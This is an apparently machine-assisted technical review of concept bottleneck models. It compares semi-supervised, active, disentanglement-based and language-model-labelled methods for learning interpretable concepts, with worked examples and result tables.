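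Even under these assumptions, the advantage disappears as the number of concepts approaches the number of inputs, or as concept noise begins to dominate target noise. Incomplete concepts can make the bottleneck worse than the ordinary model, because more data doesn't remove the error they cause. If a missing concept added a fixed 0.05 to the bottleneck's error in this example, the ordinary model would have the lower error beyond about 20,000 examples.

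## Learning concepts from few labels

In most experiments so far, researchers left missing concept labels out of the loss. Builders usually have plenty of images without concept labels, and there are better ways to use them. They can have the model predict the missing labels, or use its uncertainty to choose which labels to collect. They can also train a network to learn the structure of the images first, so that labels are needed only to name what it has learned.

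### Guessing the missing labels

Training on labelled and unlabelled examples together is called semi-supervised learning. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply it to the concept embedding model. By "unlabelled" they mean an image whose target is known but whose concepts are not. Their method, SSCBM, handles such an image in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns it into a vector, and the method finds the labelled images with the most similar vectors.
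2. It averages their concept labels, weighting each by the inverse of its distance. The result is a *pseudo-label*.
3. It makes another guess by comparing each concept's vector with the image's features at every position. This gives a heatmap, which the method averages into one score and compares with a threshold.
4. An alignment loss penalises disagreement between the two guesses.

Suppose the three nearest labelled photographs are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives them weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the first two show grey wings and the third doesn't, the pseudo-label for "grey wing" is 0.86.

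Hu and colleagues added the alignment loss because, with pseudo-labels alone, concept predictions often depended on irrelevant parts of the image. The loss may not fix this, because the wing's location isn't labelled and averaging the heatmap discards information about position. If birds with grey wings usually appear over water, the two estimates can agree because both depend on the water.

With concept labels on 10% of the data, SSCBM's concept accuracy was 2.44 percentage points below that of the best fully supervised baseline and its task accuracy was 3.93 points below, averaged over four datasets.

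FixCBM, a newer method described in *Concept-Consistent Semi-Supervised Learning for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), replaces the neighbours and heatmaps with two copies of each unlabelled image, one mildly altered, for example by flipping it, and one strongly altered. If the detector is confident about a concept on the mild copy (at least 87.6% for the birds), its prediction becomes the label for the strong copy. The weight of these labels rises gradually over the first ten passes through the data, because early predictions are unreliable. The table compares the methods with 10% of the labels. Each pair gives concept accuracy, then task accuracy.

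| Model | Birds | Animals | Blood cells | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding model, all labels | 92.3% / 69.0% | 91.3% / 90.2% | 87.1% / 99.8% | 55.5% / 62.5% |
| Embedding model, neighbours' labels only | 83.2% / 58.8% | 66.2% / 87.7% | 70.9% / 99.6% | 65.4% / 63.5% |
| SSCBM | 90.1% / 66.8% | 95.7% / 88.6% | 94.1% / 99.6% | 69.6% / 66.6% |
| FixCBM | 91.6% / 75.9% | 97.4% / 90.6% | 94.9% / 99.7% | 74.3% / 67.1% |

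On three of the four datasets, SSCBM predicted more concepts correctly with a tenth of the labels than the embedding model did with all of them. Extra correct labels shouldn't make a detector that much worse, so I suspect the fully supervised models were poorly tuned. The gap to full supervision therefore depends a lot on who trained the baseline.

A more informative comparison is with a model trained on the same 10% of the labels, without guessed labels (pseudo-labels) for the rest. On the birds, FixCBM without pseudo-labels reached 90.7% concept accuracy and 69.4% task accuracy, slightly better than SSCBM on both. Adding pseudo-labels raised concept accuracy by 0.9 points and task accuracy by 6.5 points. Using labels copied from neighbours, with no alignment loss, did worse than using no pseudo-labels. Bae, Shin and Lee had earlier designed a method to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels,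 in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (a different paper with the same title).

High task accuracy is also weak evidence that the pseudo-labels are correct. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, task accuracy stayed high even with few concept labels and no pseudo-labels, because every image still had its target label.

The usual species-level bird labels are also a poor test of semi-supervised methods, because anyone who knows an image's species can copy its concept labels from any labelled photograph of that species. These methods are more useful where images with the same target have different concepts, as in the knee data, but there the target is less helpful for guessing the missing labels.

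### Choosing which labels to collect

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) start with a network pretrained on a huge number of images, either CLIP or DINO (which was trained without captions). Other methods use CLIP to label whether a concept fits an image, and these labels are often wrong. Debole and colleagues use only the network's embeddings, the vectors it computes for images. They assume that similar images have similar vectors even when the labels are unreliable.

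An expert labels a few images, and a *Gaussian process* for each concept spreads those labels to the rest. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the labelled points, giving nearby ones more influence, and also reports how uncertain it is. Debole and colleagues measure the similarity of two embeddings z and z′ by

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where training adjusts α and ρ. At the starting values, α = 1 and ρ = 1.41, two images at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.78, and two at distance 4 have a similarity of 0.02. Far from any labelled image, the prediction falls back on a default value and the uncertainty is high. Once the Gaussian processes have predicted concepts for all the training images, a linear target predictor learns from those predictions and the target labels.

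The experiments began with 40 randomly chosen images, labelled for every concept, and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. The final total, equivalent to 340 images, was between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. For the bird images, with 112 concepts each, that still required 38,080 labels.

Debole and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. Random selection draws 60 images and labels all their concepts. Active selection draws 95 images and labels only the most uncertain image-concept pairs, up to the same total number of labels. For celebrity faces, which have 39 concepts, active selection labels 2,340 of 3,705 possible pairs. The table gives the average F1 score across concepts after the last round. This score averages how well the detector identifies presence and absence, so a detector that always answers "absent" scores below 0.5.

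| Model | Rendered shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CBM, 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| CLIP, random selection | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| CLIP, active selection | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| DINO, random selection | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINO, active selection | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Plain CBM, all labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

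Active selection is ahead by 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP, and either level or up to 0.04 behind with DINO. With only three runs per setting, I wouldn't conclude that it helps. It may also take more work, since an annotator has to open up to 95 images instead of 60 to give the same number of answers.

The pretrained embeddings seem to matter much more. After the last round with random selection, the Gaussian process beat a linear probe on the same embeddings and labels in only four of the eight combinations of dataset and network, though it won more often in the early rounds. Its clearer advantage is calibration, meaning that concepts it gives a 70% probability are present about 70% of the time. On a calibration measure where 0 is perfect, the Gaussian processes on CLIP's embeddings scored 0.02 to 0.04. The linear probes did as well on the shapes, but scored 0.28 on the faces and 0.23 on the birds.

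Rare concepts remain a problem for any method that starts with so few labels. If 2% of images show a concept, there is a 45% chance that none of the first 40 do. A Gaussian process trained only on negative examples provides little indication of which images might show the concept.

### Learning the factors before naming them

Suppose a program draws pictures of a ball, varying its position, its colour and the lighting. These quantities are called *factors*. A representation is *disentangled* if each part of it responds to a single factor. If a network could learn such a representation from unlabelled pictures, a person would need only a few labels to find out that, say, its third number represents the colour.

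Unlabelled pictures alone usually can't determine which representation is right. If two factors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures with exactly the same joint distribution. One program could then draw pictures from the factors and another could draw the same pictures from the mixtures, and no number of pictures would reveal which program was used.

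Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover the factors using additional information or assumptions. For example, the pictures may form a sequence over time, or come with a record of which factors somebody changed. The factors may influence one another, as when an object's position affects its lighting. Under suitable assumptions, researchers can prove that the factors are *identifiable* up to certain transformations, which means that any two models that fit the data perfectly can differ only by those transformations.

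The network typically recovers the true factors up to reordering and rescaling. If the factors are position and colour, it may output 3 × colour as its first number and −2 × position as its second. Each number still tracks one factor, but the pictures don't show which one or on what scale. Some methods recover each factor only up to an invertible function, such as its cube. Concept labels can supply the missing names and scales.

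Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, applied disentanglement to concept-based models. A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the image. Some concept labels help to align those numbers with the factors underlying the images. The model is also designed to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data and decline to make predictions for them. Marconato and colleagues found that GlanceNets aligned better with the underlying factors than earlier concept-based models did.

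GlanceNets assume that the concepts are independent, which is rarely true outside generated data. Birds with black wings often have black crowns, and a model trained to find independent quantities may instead learn "overall blackness" and "difference between wing and crown". *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), by the same three researchers, points out two other drawbacks. GlanceNets need a moderate number of labels, and they align with the factors that generated the data, which may not be the concepts people use. For example, a rendering program may store colour as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, while a user wants to know whether the object is "red".

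### Matching factors to concepts

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, by Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, drops the independence assumption, though its guarantee allows only weak correlations. It starts from an encoder that has already learned d numbers, M₁ to M_d, from data without concept labels, and asks how many labels it takes to connect them to d concepts. Each concept is assumed to depend on exactly one of the numbers:

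Cᵢ = Tᵢ(M_π(i)) + noise.

Here π(i) is the number that belongs to concept i, and Tᵢ converts it to the concept's scale. The *alignment map* consists of all the π(i) and Tᵢ. If π were known, finding each Tᵢ would be an ordinary regression problem.

To find both at once, Fokkema and colleagues fit one regression per concept, using all d numbers as inputs. They first turn each number into p features. One feature is enough if the concept is simply a rescaled factor, and several allow for curves. With n labelled examples, the regression for concept i minimises

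(1/n) Σ (Cᵢ − Σⱼ φ(Mⱼ) · βⱼ)² + λ√p Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖,

where the first sum runs over the examples, φ(Mⱼ) contains the features of the jth number and βⱼ their weights. The penalty at the end is the *Group Lasso*. It works like the sparsity penalty for target predictors but treats all the weights of one number as a group, so it tends to set a whole group to zero or keep it. The group with the largest weights, measured by ‖βⱼ‖, indicates which number belongs to the concept.

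Because the regressions are separate, two concepts may pick the same number. Suppose they give these group sizes:

| Concept | M₁ | M₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Position | 0.7 | 0.1 |

M₁ scores highest for both concepts. Rather than choosing for each concept separately, the matching step compares complete assignments and takes the one with the largest total score. Assigning M₁ to colour and M₂ to position scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while assigning M₂ to colour and M₁ to position scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the second assignment is chosen. A standard algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all, in time proportional to d³.

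### How many labels the theorem asks for

Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated weights are accurate to within E if the number of labelled examples satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E², where c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)).

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the concept values, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails for any of the concepts. The parameter a must be above 1 and controls how correlated the factors may be. The features are first rescaled to a variance of 1. E must be at most half the size of the concept's true weights to guarantee the right match.

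If each factor has one feature (p = 1), and a = 2, σ = 0.1, E = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, then c = 1 + 24/7 = 4.43, and the terms outside the large brackets come to 64 × 4.43² × 0.01 / 0.25 = 50.2. With 10 concepts, log(d/δ) = log 200 = 5.30, so the brackets contain 1 + 6.5 + 42.4 = 49.9, and the bound is about 2,500 examples. With 100 concepts, the brackets contain 69.6, and the bound is about 3,500.

Ten times as many concepts thus require only 40% more examples. However, each example needs a label for every concept, so the number of judgements rises from about 25,000 to about 350,000. Doubling the noise σ to 0.2 quadruples the bound, to about 10,000 examples for the 10 concepts.

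These numbers of examples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In this example, the noise is a tenth as large as the effect of a typical change in the factor, so if π were known, 20 examples would determine the weight to within about 0.02. Much of the bound comes from allowing correlations. If a is very large, so that almost no correlation is allowed, c approaches 1 and the bound for 10 concepts falls to about 130 examples.

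### What happened with 20 and 100 labels

Fokkema and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of generated data. One has ten factors scrambled by a random neural network. The other, Temporal Causal3DIdent, has rendered images of objects such as a teapot or a cow, with varying position, rotation, colour, background and lighting. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong factor, averaged over 50 runs. Guessing at random among ten factors would give 0.90. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are encoders from earlier work on causal representation learning.

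| Data and encoder | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | R² with 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled factors, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Scrambled factors, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Rendered images, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Rendered images, iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

In three of the four cases, 20 to 100 labelled examples were enough for a nearly perfect match, far fewer than the 2,500 in the worked example. In the fourth case, iVAE on the scrambled factors, a fifth of the matches were still wrong at 100 examples and 2% at 1,000. A simpler matching method, which pairs concepts and factors by rank correlation, still got 17% of its matches wrong at 100 examples on the CITRIS-VAE representation, and 7% at 1,000.

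Concept values can be inaccurate even when the matches are correct. The last column gives R², the share of a concept's variation that its matched factor explains. With iVAE on the scrambled factors, every match was right at 10,000 examples, but R² was only 0.28. More flexible regressions raised R² on the rendered images. A small neural network reached 0.65 for CITRIS-VAE and 0.74 for iVAE, but needed roughly a hundred times as much computation. On the scrambled factors, even the neural network reached only 0.31 with the iVAE representation. Labels used only for matching and rescaling can't restore information that the encoder has mixed up or lost.

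The label counts also leave out some of the supervision. The encoders for the rendered images learned from 250,000 time steps, each with a record of which factors the program had just replaced with random values, and photographs don't come with such a record. Fokkema and colleagues also trained networks to predict the true factor values so that they could sort CITRIS-VAE's 32 outputs into one group per factor. At each number of examples, they report results for the penalty strength λ that worked best out of eight. Someone with only 20 labelled examples would struggle to identify that strength.

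### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem assumes that the encoder has recovered the factors perfectly, apart from their order and scale. The R² values show that the encoders in the experiments had not, so matching can work without perfect recovery. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that case, and the number of labels needed depended heavily on the encoder.

It also limits the correlation between any two factors to 1/(14a), which is 0.036 for a = 2 and at most 0.071 for any a. This limit applies to the labelled sample, where small correlations arise by chance. Even if ten factors are independent, a random sample of 2,500 examples has about a 97% chance that at least one of the 45 pairs exceeds 0.036. A builder could check the encoder's numbers before any labelling and choose examples that satisfy the limit. But when two factors are strongly related in the world, there may be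 too few suitable examples.

The limit is probably much stricter than the method needs. In simulations with 60 factors and correlations of up to 0.99, Fokkema and colleagues found that the matching still worked well at high correlations if λ was well chosen. They also had some success with curves that the regression couldn't represent exactly. Another version of the method uses kernels to fit almost any smooth curve, but its matches are guaranteed to become correct only as the number of labels grows without limit, and the guarantee doesn't specify how many labels are enough.

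The assumption that concepts correspond to factors looks hardest to meet with photographs. In the experiments, a program drew the images from the same quantities that served as concepts, so the concepts matched the factors by design, and the labels contained no annotators' mistakes. Fokkema and colleagues extend the theorem to concepts that depend on a group of factors, but each group can still serve only one concept. A yes-or-no label such as "striped wing" also doesn't fit the assumed model, in which the concept varies continuously with its factor and has normally distributed noise.

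A test on real data would need individually labelled photographs, correlated concepts, and an encoder trained without a record of which factors changed. It would also need to count every label used and include concepts for which the encoder has learned no factor. When there are as many concepts as factors, the matching step assigns a factor to every concept, however poor the fit. If the encoder has no factor for stripes, the matching step may assign "striped wing" to the factor for lighting. A builder would notice this only by checking predictions on labelled photographs that were not used for fitting.

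## Using other models to supply concepts and labels

Even a method that works with a few dozen labels needs a person to choose the concepts and provide those labels. Many recent methods get both from other models. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each concept fits each image. The detector then learns to reproduce the vision-language model's scores, including its mistakes.

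### The label-free procedure

The standard example is the label-free CBM, from Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They start with a trained image network, freeze it, and build a CBM on top of it in five steps:

1. They prompt the language model GPT-3 with three questions about every class: which features matter most for recognising it, what usually appears around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers include "a wet suit" and "flippers".
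2. They delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that nearly repeat a class name or another phrase, and phrases that get low CLIP scores on all the training images.
3. CLIP turns each image and each phrase into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is the score for that pair. These scores replace the concept labels.
4. They train a concept layer, which maps the frozen network's features to one number per concept, to match the scores. They drop any concept that it matches poorly.
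5. They fit a sparse linear target predictor, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, to the ordinary class labels.

In one run on CIFAR-10, GPT-3 produced 177 phrases. The filters removed 3 for length, 10 for resembling a class ("a cat", "vehicle"), 10 for duplicating another phrase ("the ocean", because "the sea" was already there) and 7 for low CLIP scores. The check in step 4 removed 5 more, including "a coffee mug", which left 142. Filtering hardly affects accuracy, but without it the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

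Step 4 uses an unusual measure of fit. For one concept, let q hold the layer's outputs on all the training images and p the CLIP scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where each entry is cubed separately. An image two standard deviations above the average counts as 8 and an image one standard deviation above it counts as 1, so the layer mainly learns to agree with CLIP on the clearest examples.

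| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Same, with sparse last layer | Label-free CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Nobody had built a CBM for ImageNet before. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so labelling every image for 4,505 concepts would take almost six billion labels. Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor.

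To check the names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten ImageNet images that activated each concept most. The workers agreed that the name fitted in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for names that CLIP had given to neurons of the ordinary network. This tests only the images with the highest activations, so a detector could pass while missing most examples of its concept.

The concept lists also have faults. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) reports that "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" were among the bird concepts that survived the filters. A photograph can't show a voice, so the unit labelled "loud, rasping voice" must respond to something else.

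### Post-hoc CBMs and LaBo

The post-hoc CBM is slightly older and simpler. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) represent each concept by a fixed vector v in the space of the frozen network's features a. The concept's value for an image is (a · v) / ‖v‖², which measures how far the image lies in the direction of v. Only the sparse target predictor needs training.

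They get the vectors in two ways. The first is to fit a concept activation vector for each concept, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. This still needs human labels, but they can come from another dataset. The second is to use CLIP as the frozen network and take its vector for a phrase that names the concept, such as "stripes", which needs no labelled images. They drew the phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". ConceptNet has few entries for specialised names, and when Oikarinen and colleagues used it to list concepts for the birds, their model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 2.2%.

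On CIFAR-100, the post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% accuracy with 170 labelled concepts and 60.0% with 527 phrases, while the original network reached 70.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised the CBM's accuracy to 69.1% by adding a side channel from the features to the target, but with this channel the named concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

LaBo, short for "language in a bottle", also feeds CLIP's scores to a linear predictor without training a concept layer. According to Debole and colleagues, it differs from the post-hoc CBM mainly in using a language model to write the concepts, more than 2,000 for the bird dataset. LaBo has to run CLIP on every new image, whereas a label-free CBM needs CLIP only during training.

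### Finding the features first

A list written in advance may contain concepts that the network can't detect, and leave out ones that it relies on. Some builders therefore find features in the network first and name them afterwards. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations a as a longer or shorter list of features h, most of them zero, and reconstructs a from them. Its training loss is

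‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|,

where â is the reconstruction and the second term penalises active features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

The easiest way to name a feature is to find the word whose CLIP vector lies closest to it. A method called discover-then-name does this, but the names can be odd. In a comparison in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the method's explanation for a photograph of a melanoma consisted mainly of "magnesium" and "ted".

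De Santis and colleagues name concepts more carefully in their own model, M-CBM. They show GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a short description. They treat this description as a guess. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept by whether they show it, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels, so the final detector follows the description rather than the original feature. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) follows a similar order, using a multimodal model to summarise and score the extracted concepts before selecting among them.

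The table compares accuracy when an average of five concepts accounts for 95% of the contributions to a class score.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

M-CBM depends heavily on the labelling model. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, and accuracy fell by about two points on the bird dataset and by 15 points on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the open model gave concepts vaguer names, which left 1,768 distinct concepts instead of 2,648.

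*AnyBottle* reduces the number of concepts that need names. In each round, it fits the outputs of an unconstrained "teacher" network using the features chosen so far, which leaves a remainder R. It then takes the images with the largest remainders and finds the features active in regions that influence the teacher's output but not yet the bottleneck's. From these, it adds the feature with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ holds the activations of feature j on all images. On ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

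The final predictor can also stop before using every concept. During training, it receives only the first few concepts in the order of selection, with the number drawn at random each time, so it learns to predict from any number of them. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

The features are named last, and a person can realistically check a few dozen names. This check matters because *AnyBottle* selects features for agreement with the teacher. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, the bottleneck will too.

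### Concept bottlenecks for text

The same recipes work for text once a language model replaces the image network. *AnyBottle* cites a text bottleneck that prompts a language model for new concepts based on the examples the current bottleneck gets wrong. *AnyBottle*'s own tests used features from the language model Gemma. With about 94 concepts, it sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear probe on all 31,477 active features. On the harder task of classifying sentences in medical abstracts by their role, it reached 76.0% with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% for the full probe.

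The names fit less well than these accuracies suggest. In a test of the names, one language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict the feature's activation on new texts. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.47 for the news articles and 0.53 for the abstracts.

Generating text is harder for a concept bottleneck than classifying it. A concept layer can sit just before the layer that scores every possible next word, so that raising the value of "polite" should make the text more polite. But a few hundred concepts can't determine whether the next word is "the" or "a", so a generator needs either a vast number of concepts or a side channel for the information they leave out. If the side channel also carries information about politeness, changing the "polite" concept may have little effect.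 Choosing one of four news topics takes far less information than choosing the next word, so good results on topic labels don't show that this problem is solved.

### Random words as concepts

Meaningless concepts often give almost the same task accuracy as meaningful ones, so high accuracy is not good evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose with the number of random vectors, and CBMs with the same number of named concepts did only slightly better.

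For example, suppose a layer has two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and two random "concepts" are c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. The target predictor can recover the original activations exactly, as a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7, and then classify the image as the ordinary network would. With more units, this works once there are as many random concepts as independent directions in which the activations vary, and there may be far fewer such directions than units.

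A sparse predictor makes this kind of recovery harder, but sparsity doesn't help if the labels reveal the class. VLG-CBM gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. To save computation, the detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned that concept. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the unconstrained network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. This is because a phrase that can be marked "present" only in photographs of one species is practically a label for that species.

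Accuracy dropped for both real and random phrases when Grounding DINO looked for every concept in every image. With M-CBM, real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts explained a prediction, but the advantage mostly disappeared at ten. Comparisons between these models therefore mean little unless they use the same number of concepts per prediction and include random words as a control.

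### Machine labels compared with expert ones

Debole and colleagues tested the labels separately from the choice of concepts. They gave every method the concept list that the human annotators had used, so differences between lists could not affect the results. Each pair in the table gives precision, then recall, averaged over concepts. LLaVA is a small vision-language model that answers questions about images.

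| Labelling model | Rendered shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The rendered shapes look easiest to a person, but they resemble few of the images that these models learned from. CLIP did poorly even though Debole and colleagues used human labels to set its cutoff for each concept. Grounding DINO's bird labels look excellent, though this may be partly because VLG-CBM restricts concepts to particular species, if the experiment kept that step. GPT-4.1 agreed less well with people. When De Santis and colleagues compared its answers with the original labels for individual bird photographs, it matched 69.5% of them when it saw 25 photographs at once and 74.0% when it saw one at a time. Many of the mismatches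 are probably the annotators' errors.

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the different labels to predict the celebrity's gender, the bird's species, or whether a red pill appears among the shapes. In the table, disentanglement is 1 if each learned concept carries information about only one true concept. Impurity and leakage are best at 0. Impurity measures how much the links among the learned concepts differ from those among the true ones, and leakage measures how much better the learned concepts predict the target than the true ones do.

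| Dataset | Model | Target F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement | Impurity | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes | CBM, expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Shapes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Faces | CBM, expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
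| Faces | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Faces | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Faces | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Birds | CBM, expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Birds | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

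The low values in the AUC column look more like average precision. Guessing should give an AUC of 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that the detectors tend to rank images without a concept above images with it. Average precision can be that low because guessing gives only the share of positive examples. Comparisons within a dataset should still hold, and expert labels gave the best concept scores on every dataset. On the faces, all three machine-labelled models predicted the target better than the expert-labelled CBM, although their concept scores were much worse.

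In their abstract, Debole and colleagues write that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated". Their figures only partly support this. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so more accurate concepts were usually more disentangled and less impure. The exception was leakage, which had no clear relation to disentanglement or impurity but rose with the target score (correlation 0.64). A builder can therefore learn a good deal about the concepts by measuring their accuracy.

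### A cheaper labeller with its own mistakes

The main arguments for machine labels are cost and scale. De Santis and colleagues spent roughly $0.16 per concept to name it and label about 1,000 images for it, or about $420 for all 2,648 ImageNet concepts. At five seconds per judgement, people would need about 3,700 hours to produce as many labels. Models can also supply concepts and labels in fields that have no labelled concepts. For chest x-rays of collapsed lungs, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) took concepts from GPT-4o and scores from CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

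The labels are also least trustworthy in specialised fields. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is unreliable for concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas. Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend human labels for medical datasets that have them.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs show water and 10 of those show a boat. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it finds water, 30 labels are wrong, and a detector can match all 100 labels by learning to recognise water. Had the 30 errors fallen at random, recognising water would not have helped to reproduce them. For a linear detector on frozen features, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that wrong labels do no harm if

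average of (machine label − true label) × aⱼ = 0

for every unit aⱼ. A unit that is 1 for water and 0 otherwise gives 0.3 in the boat example. Random errors largely cancel out if there are enough images, although in the bird data of Park and colleagues there were not.

Schmalwasser and colleagues showed the difference on generated pictures of single objects in 36 classes, such as "red striped square". In the last column, the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes replaces the fitted target predictor.

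| Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Target accuracy, fitted predictor | Target accuracy, correct rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True, with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True, but on pictures in another style | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The predictor learns to work with whatever the concept layer outputs, so its accuracy doesn't reveal when the concepts are wrong. Correcting a concept can therefore make the model's answer worse. Grounding DINO's 85% score is also misleading. It rarely detected the concepts, but most of them are absent from any one picture, so marking a concept absent is usually correct.

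The last row concerns post-hoc CBMs that borrow human labels from another dataset. Builders can detect poor concept transfer without any new concept labels by training a classifier to tell the two datasets' images apart. The more easily the classifier separated them, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

Newer labelling models will probably make fewer mistakes than CLIP or GPT-4.1, but checking this for a particular set of concepts requires human labels. With 100 hand-labelled images per concept, the standard error of the agreement rate is at most five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect labels as poor as CLIP's in the last table, if the sample includes enough images that show the concept.

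## Testing whether a detector has learned the intended concept

Even flawless concept labels can leave a detector responding to the wrong thing. Suppose that 1,000 photographs have perfect labels for "cow" and "mountain":

| | Mountain | No mountain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| No cow | 25 | 475 |

The "cow" and "mountain" labels agree in 950 of the 1,000 photographs, so a "cow" detector that responds only to mountains is right 95% of the time. It will score about the same on held-out photographs from the same source. A detector that responds to cows but misses a few distant ones might also score 95%, so the builder can't tell from the score which of the two she has.

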